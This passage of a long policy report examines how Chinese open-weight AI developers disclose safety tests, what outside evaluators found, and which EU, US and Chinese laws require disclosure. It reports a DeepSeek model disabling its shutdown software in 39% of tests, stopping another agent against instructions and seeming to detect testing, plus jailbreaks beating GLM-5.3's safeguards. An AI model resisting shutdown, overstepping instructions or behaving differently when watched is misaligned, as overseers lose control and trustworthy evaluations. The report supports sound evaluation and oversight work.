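
The filtering doubled the number of failures, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The unfiltered model gained 57.2 points and the filtered one gained 47.7. Good hackers are usually good programmers, so a model that improves at general coding will probably improve at exploiting software even if it has read little about attacks.

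An attacker might also recover the lost 9.5 points by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²). The true figure would be lower because failures aren't independent: some tasks are too hard for the model. Moonshot's comparison does not show how an attacker who retries would fare with either version.

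An attacker could also put the missing material back by training the model further on hacking texts. Moonshot's three scores come from models it trained itself, and none measures how quickly someone else could undo the filtering.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot has published neither the test nor the unfiltered version. Moonshot is right to keep the unfiltered version private, since releasing it would defeat the purpose of the filtering. But it could make the result more useful by publishing the scores of several well-known open models on the same test, so readers could see whether 81.0% is ordinary or exceptional.

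Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier appears to include closed models. If the best open-weight model scored 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scored 95, Moonshot could publish weights that score 90 and still meet this aim, although attackers would have gained a much better tool that no company could monitor or switch off. DeepSeek's policy would put the same model in L2 and require further analysis. Moonshot's aim is easier to meet, but Moonshot did give up some capability, which DeepSeek has not yet had to do under its policy.

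Moonshot defended open release by arguing that it would let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. This argument is reasonable for a model that is good at finding flaws, and it implies that the filtering also disadvantaged defenders.

Two of Moonshot's documents also give different hallucination rates (the share of answers in which a model states something false as fact). Different questions or scoring rules might explain the gap, as they did for K3's legal scores, but a customer comparing models needs to know which figure applies.

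Moonshot planned to publish the K3.1 Pro weights by November 4. The Indian Express's report came out before that date, so it does not show whether Moonshot kept to the plan or which documents came with the weights. In the announcement, Moonshot did warn future users of the weights about the model's hacking ability, which it had not done in K3's launch post.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Z.AI

Other large Chinese developers have also begun to publish more, though unevenly. Alibaba has published a usage policy and guard models, but its model card for Qwen3.5-4B includes no safety results.

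Tencent had two outside firms, the Israeli-American start-up Alice and the Beijing company Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). In this respect Tencent did better than DeepSeek, whose commissioned evaluation of V4-Pro came out more than three months after the model.

Z.AI wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia in September 2026. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* describes this work as a check of the risks of Z.AI's models, but Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* more accurately describes it as building a framework. A framework sets out how a company should test, but readers still need the results for each model. ChinaTechNews repeats a claim that DeepSeek's policy is China's first frontier risk policy tailored to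 open weights. This is doubtful because Z.AI had helped write a detailed framework on the same subject three months earlier.

Concordia evaluated V4-Pro, co-wrote Z.AI's framework, and helped write the general framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek cites. Báo Mới reports that it also has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. Its expertise has probably helped several companies improve quickly. But many of the Chinese firms now publishing safety documents rely on the same advisers and may share their blind spots.

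### Why the companies changed

Growing capability is the simplest explanation, and it fits Moonshot best. An exploit score that rises from 33.3% to 90.5% without safeguards is a good reason to worry about publishing the weights. The explanation fits DeepSeek less well, since Concordia found V4-Pro behind other open models in every risk area. But DeepSeek's policy is about future models, and it makes sense for a company to write the rules before it needs them. The timing also fits a wider shift toward caution. 刘 notes that Anthropic had just postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

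Regulation probably explains some of the structure of DeepSeek's documents. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, which are almost the same as DeepSeek's four areas, except that the European list also includes radiological and nuclear dangers. The headings in the V4 card, such as "model dependencies" and "technical means for model integration", closely match the code's standard documentation form, so DeepSeek very likely had European rules in mind when it designed the card. But DeepSeek filled in that form without publishing any test results, so regulation alone does not explain the promise to publish a summary of results.

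Chinese rules are a weaker explanation for Moonshot's filtering. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before the K3.1 Pro launch. Moonshot must have filtered its training text well before that, because a developer can't remove a text from a model after training on it. Moonshot may still have known what officials were planning. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that people had predicted a forced move to closed models ever since R1, but open releases had continued. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, write that Chinese state support has helped those releases but may not continue. A company that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has a reason to show officials that it can do so safely.

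Reputation abroad gives both companies a similar reason to disclose more. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that the Trump administration had floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג* notes that the United States, Australia and the Czech Republic have restricted or banned DeepSeek in government systems. A safety report from a credible outsider might reassure foreign customers. DeepSeek took a risk by commissioning one whose findings it could not change, so it probably wanted more than good publicity. Headlines concentrated on the model's resistance to being shut down, and ynet suggested that more governments might blacklist the company as a result.

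DeepSeek has commercial reasons both to release its weights and to withhold them. Openness is a large part of its appeal, because businesses can run its models on their own computers and keep their data there. But free weights also let rival hosts sell access to DeepSeek's models. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek doesn't release its strongest models for download, corporate customers may come to depend more on its cloud service. The policy would then let DeepSeek justify a profitable decision on safety grounds. Since the L3 analysis stays internal, outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had withheld a model for safety or commercial reasons.

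DeepSeek would be just as tempted to release a model if Alibaba or Moonshot had published the weights of an equally capable one, because it would lose customers by holding its own back. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet faced that conflict under its policy.

DeepSeek published safety tests in 2025 when *Nature*'s referees asked for them, but left them out of the V3.2 documents less than three months later, when no referee was involved. Pressure from someone who can insist on an answer seems to have mattered more than a steady change of conviction. The December policy is DeepSeek's first public promise to report results with every release, so outsiders can now hold the company to it.

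## What do outside tests add?

Outside testers have examined several Chinese models since 2025 and found things that Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek had left out of their own documents. One argument against a duty to report is that anyone can examine an open model. Whether outside tests can replace the developer's report depends largely on when the results came out and what the testers could access.

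### Two governments test Kimi K3

Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 included no hacking tests. On July 23, 2026, a week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published results from such tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two of them.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2%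 for the leading American models. K3 never got as far as running code of its choice, which the leading American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI calls "The Last Ones". The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it a way in.

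K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models normally run behind filters, but the institutes tested versions without them. The 76.2% therefore measures what those models can do without their filters, while the 32.2% is close to what any K3 customer could get. An ordinary criminal choosing between K3 and the American models in July 2026 would have faced a much smaller gap, and perhaps one in K3's favour.

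*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights on July 27, the date it had announced at launch. The assessment did not delay the release, though it may have affected the company's plans in other ways.

### Four testers and GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a strong example of what outside testing can add. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Z.ai's results alongside CAISI's in each area. CAISI tested three areas for which Z.ai had reported no results: hacking, safeguards, and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

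CAISI also checked Z.AI's marketing claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language.

On hacking, three groups using different tests reached similar conclusions. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only got as far as the still older Opus 4.5. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it solved none of the challenges in a suite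 of long attack scenarios. A developer's own report, however honest, can't show that independent groups agree.

The testers seem to disagree about refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added published jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how a request is worded. If so, they would stop careless attackers but barely hinder those who don't reveal their motive.

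SaferAI also had trouble with its comparison model, Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it. Government testers avoid this problem because they can get American models without the filters. A private group can download the open model but needs cooperation from a competing model's developer to compare how dangerous the two are.

Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, which first reported SaferAI's findings.

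### DeepSeek, tested in Washington and Beijing

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025, the same month that *Nature* printed the company's safety report on R1. The evaluation used existing tests of hacking, software engineering and scientific knowledge. CAISI then used it as a baseline for later work, reporting that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics.

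To make such comparisons, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). Fitting this formula to the results of many models on many tasks places all the models on one scale, even if no two took exactly the same tests. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. For example, if the weaker model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points ahead solves it about 71% of the time (10 to 4). Launch tables provide no such common scale because each developer picks its own tests.

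The evaluation did not visibly change what DeepSeek published, since the V3.2 documents two months later left out safety testing.

A year later, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another task, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering.

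Someone building an agent on the model can use the first of these findings immediately by adding an explicit instruction about shutdown, although the 2% shows that the instruction doesn't always work.

Fangcun said it had no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It ran its tests through DeepSeek's public API, so the results describe the hosted service and may not hold for a downloaded copy. The difference could be large, as it was in Concordia's shutdown tests of V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Fangcun's results.

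### When the results arrived

| Model | Announcement and hosted access | Weights | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | August 2025 | CAISI, September 30, 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 13, 2026, for subscribers | June 16 | CAISI (2026), finished July 8 and published July 17; SaferAI, summer |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced August 14, 2026, with access widened in steps | Planned for two weeks later | CAISI, September 17; Anthropic, September 29 |
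| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | October 17, 2026 | No date in The Straits Times | Fangcun, tests run October 4 to 25 |

Of these models, only K3 clearly had an outside test result before its weights were released. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 but finished 22 days after the model became available to download, and published the results nine days later. That is quick for a government agency evaluating a large model on its own servers, but too late to affect the release.

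Oddly, Fangcun's testing began 13 days before DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Fangcun may have spent that time on the earlier V4 models that it used for comparison. Many people were relying on V4.1 Flash before the tests ended. Fangcun reports that in the week after the model's release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models.

### Was the wait for Kimi K3's weights a staged release?

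Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and an independent test appeared during that time. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI's partners studied before the full model was public.

There was no sign that the outside tests could change the plan to release the weights. Moonshot set the release deadline before the institutes had published anything, and their results came only four days before it. Özcan and colleagues propose that risk assessment and demonstrated safety should decide how open a model becomes. By that standard, the interval before K3's weights were due was only a stage in a product launch.

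The test was also less thorough than it would have been with the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran a limited selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they did not explain the obstacle. It may have been secrecy, since sending private questions to a company's servers may reveal them to the company. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the model. UK AISI planned to wait until Moonshot released the weights before giving K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Outsiders therefore could not examine K3 as thoroughly before its release, when they had the best chance to influence it.

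The interval was still of some use, because people who downloaded K3 on July 27 could already know how it compared with other models at hacking. If the institutes had found it equal to the best American models, Moonshot would have had to either release it with that finding public or explain a delay. GLM-5.2's subscribers had it only three days before everyone else, which left no time for outside results to come out first.

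Z.AI came closer to a real staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. That praise came from an organisation with ties to Z.AI, as the two published a risk framework together soon afterwards.

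Z.AI said it had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the download, so filters added during a release delay mainly protect the hosted version. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that when researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 a month after the planned release date, simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

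### What the weights don't contain

The simplest way for outsiders to get results in time is for the developer to invite them to test the model before release, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. An invitation also gives them things they can't get by downloading the model.

Z.AI could search its training data for the test questions, but CAISI, as an outside tester, could only compare scores. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public SWE-bench Verified test and 41.7% on the private PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by more on the private test, as one would expect if it had memorised some of the public one. But PortBench may instead demand skills that GLM-5.2 lacks.

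K3's uneven record raises the same difficulty. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggested this might explain why K3 was good at general coding but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain little about hacking. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had simply done little training on hacking. Someone with a copy of K3 can't easily tell which is right.

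Outsiders also lack the model versions that a developer builds but doesn't release. The European Union's code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, asks companies to give outside evaluators access to a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Anyone who downloads the weights can inspect the calculations and the reasoning, which is more than most testers of closed models can do, but they don't get the least restricted version. Moonshot could show what its filtering of K3.1 Pro achieved only because it had an unfiltered version to compare it with.

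In principle, outsiders could make their own unrestricted version of an open model by removing the refusals or training it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the government testers haven't done so. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. UK AISI said its setup probably slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. Further training is also expensive for a model as large as GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The most thorough published test of an altered open model is still OpenAI's test of its own gpt-oss.

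Outside testers may need information from the developer to test a released model fairly. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI had published for mathematics questions, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.AI's benchmark results, which confirmed that it had set up the model correctly. If Z.AI had published neither the prompt nor the scores, CAISI could have underestimated GLM-5.2 without noticing.

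### Which models get tested

CAISI, UK AISI, SaferAI and Irregular tested GLM-5.2 because it was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world. UK AISI says it picks open models likely to lead in hacking ability. That is a sensible use of a small team's time, but it leaves most models without outside testing, including small ones that run on a laptop and are easiest for a criminal to modify at home.

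Some well-known models also get little attention from outside testers. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent, said in July that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". That was slightly overstated, since CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek's models the year before, but it is fair for topics other than hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 only on hacking. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

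Requiring developers to report test results would fill many of these gaps with little effort, because the developer of an obscure model is often the only one with a reason to test it.

### The testers' own weaknesses

Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so the 39% figure could be too low. It could also be too high, if the model treats an obviously staged shutdown as a puzzle with nothing at stake. To settle the question, testers would need scenarios that the model can't tell from real work, or evidence from actual use, which the hosting company is better placed to collect.

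Testers also have interests. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its charts sort models into American and Chinese. But its findings haven't all favored one side. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open models. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the K3 results also undercut Washington's anxiety about Chinese open-source AI.

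Anthropic has a more obvious interest in the GLM-5.3 results, because it sells closed models and its researchers reported that the attacks that beat GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues chose the attacks and have inside knowledge of Claude's defences, so their comparison deserves less trust than a neutral group's would. Their claim about GLM-5.3 is easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power can run the same model. They also acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders.

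Testers' less obvious interests matter as well. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek for its V4.1 tests, but it had tested Tencent's Hy4 before release, and a firm that wants more such work has a reason not to alarm developers. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues publicly that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, but they are reasons to prefer findings that several groups with different interests have reproduced, as happened with GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

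The testers' reports also have some of the faults of launch tables. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the K3 assessment listed the same model at 24.4% on the same benchmark, without explaining the change. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points or 11, depending on which score one uses. Shen notes that the assessment does not name the American models behind the 76.2% average, so readers can't check that figure against other results.

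## Which disclosures does the law require?

Few developers of open-weight models have to publish a safety test result. Developers mostly choose what to publish about their models, though laws now limit that choice in some places. The European Union's rules for AI models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's start on January 1, 2027. The European rules require developers to send evaluation results to a regulator, but exempt most open models from doing so. California's rules require publication, but only for models with an exceptionally large training run.

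### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations, so the rules cover models small enough to run on a laptop. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. Offering the model for download counts as putting it on the market.

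The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the law, which sets the basic duties. Most of the other duties in this table apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt | Required |
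| Information on capabilities, limits and integration | Downstream developers | Exempt | Required |
| A copyright policy | The AI Office can ask about it | Required | Required |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Required | Required |
| Notice that the model has systemic risk | The Commission, within two weeks | Does not apply | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Does not apply | Required |

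Only one document in the table must be made public, and it covers training data. Evaluation results go to officials, who must keep them confidential.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) interprets the exemption as requiring unrestricted use, so a licence that forbids certain uses may not qualify. On that reading, a developer that followed Chae and colleagues' advice and wrote a usage policy into its licence would lose the exemption and have to give regulators and downstream developers more documentation.

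The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than this suggests, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

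Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This group includes DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cutoff. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models still apply, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026.

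### The Code of Practice

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The transparency chapter, written by a group that Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led, includes a form for documenting a model. The form specifies whether each item is for downstream developers or the authorities. Signatories complete the documentation by the time they put a model on the market and keep old versions for ten years. They normally answer requests from downstream developers within 14 days. The Code encourages them to consider making the information public but does not require it. The chapter does not apply to developers of exempt open models.

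The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories evaluate the model, decide whether its risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting the model on the market. This timing is valuable for open-weight models because the developer can still hold the model back. The Code requires signatories to submit the report, but not to get the AI Office's approval. They must publish summaries of these reports only "as necessary".

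The Code makes one concession based on marginal risk, and it covers only security. A signatory does not have to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one people can already download, and the protection can end when the signatory publishes the weights. The signatory must still test the model and report on it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the day it releases such a model, the developer must publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic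 risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 comes closer than the EU Act to a legal duty to publish evaluations. It has no exemption for open weights, and it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as a release. The law also limits one kind of marginal-risk argument. A developer can disregard dangerous information only if the public can already get it from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). It can't dismiss a chemical weapons recipe merely because a rival's open model would give the same answer. However, developers only have to publish summaries, and they can redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety.

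Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these developers.

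Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is similar, but from 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an independent body. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. An auditor could check a developer's account against its internal records, which someone who only downloads the weights can't do. New York and Illinois, like California, select developers by scale rather than by whether they publish weights.

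### The federal government

No federal law requires developers to publish evaluations of open models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

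The Trump administration runs a voluntary review of AI models, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. Export law does not cover published weights either. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

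### China

China regulates public AI services more closely than model downloads. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services cover both open and closed models and deal mainly with matters such as content control and users' rights. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

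A 2024 technical standard for this process, TC260-003, required companies to test that a model refused at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. So Chinese developers with public chatbots have refusal rates to show officials, even when their model cards contain none. The questions mostly concern forbidden content, and the test covers the service as the company runs it, so the results are weak evidence of how an altered copy of the weights would behave.

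China has not yet passed a law specifically for open weights. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, made at a court-sponsored meeting in May 2026:

- Developers of basic open-source technology would file with regulators.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed.

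By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public. The Ministry of Commerce had also met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Webster argues that the government could stop an open release if it wanted to, and that it evidently has not considered the risk of any release so far unacceptable. Officials might not ban a riskier release, because they could instead require safeguards such as removing dangerous material from training data.

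The ministry's draft export controls of October 16, 2026 are closer to becoming law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. R1's weights would therefore be exempt, while a new model on the restricted list would presumably need a licence before its developer published the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The ministry would learn more about coming releases through registration, but foreign users would not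 get any test results from it.

### One model under several laws

Suppose a French start-up with $40 million in annual revenue uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. The training run is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half of California's threshold. The table shows how the start-up's disclosure duties change with its circumstances, assuming it has signed the EU's Code and has no larger model.

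| Developer and training run | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| French, $40 million in revenue, 5 × 10^25 | Full documentation and a Model Report, which a small firm may shorten | Nothing |
| French, $2 billion, 5 × 10^25 | Full documentation and a full Model Report | Nothing |
| Chinese, $2 billion, 5 × 10^25 | The same, plus a representative in the EU | Nothing |
| French, $40 million, 5 × 10^24 | Training summary and copyright policy only | Nothing |
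| French, $40 million, 2 × 10^26 | As in the first row | Basic information about the model, without risk results |
| Chinese, $2 billion, 2 × 10^26 | As in the third row | Safety framework and a summary of risk assessments with results |

Revenue makes little difference in the EU, but in California it decides whether a developer above the compute threshold must publish risk results. The EU's rules apply to models released in its market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese company would also have to meet China's filing rules if it ran a public chatbot there, regardless of training compute. The company in the second row, with $2 billion in revenue, can release a model trained with five times the EU's compute threshold without having to give Californians any safety information.

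### Capable models below the thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because more compute has usually meant a more capable model. That link weakens as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below both thresholds. If the model trained in two years had an open-source licence, the EU's exemption would apply again.

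Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, already fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 53. An open developer that trained as efficiently, or saved compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, could publish equally capable weights and have no duties under the law.

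The EU can correct for this by designating a model that falls below the threshold. But officials may learn how capable an open model is only after its release, when people have already downloaded it. California will adjust more slowly, because a state agency will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027. Lawmakers could use capability tests instead, as DeepSeek does in its policy, but they would have to decide who runs the tests, and developers would have a reason to score badly on them.

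### Enforcement after the weights are public

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, and for a firm with €40 million it would be more than a third of annual turnover.

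The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the strongest measures, which include asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures work on a hosted model but not on downloaded copies. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 wrote on Hugging Face that they had retired these image models partly to prepare for the AI Act. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

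The EU's duties also do not apply to the altered copies that worry safety researchers. The Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the French start-up's model, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals. A person who uploads an altered copy would therefore have no documentation duties under these rules, although other laws may forbid what people do with it.

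Enforcement can still influence the developer's next release, because a company that wants European customers has a reason to avoid fines. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets officials request developer documents that outsiders can't obtain, which may include unpublished test results.

The AI Office first used that power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler's date is probably right because it fits the timing of Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests had gone out that week.

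One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese firms were among the recipients but does not name them. It is too early to tell whether the Commission could make a company with no European office pay a fine.

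### Have the laws changed what open developers publish?

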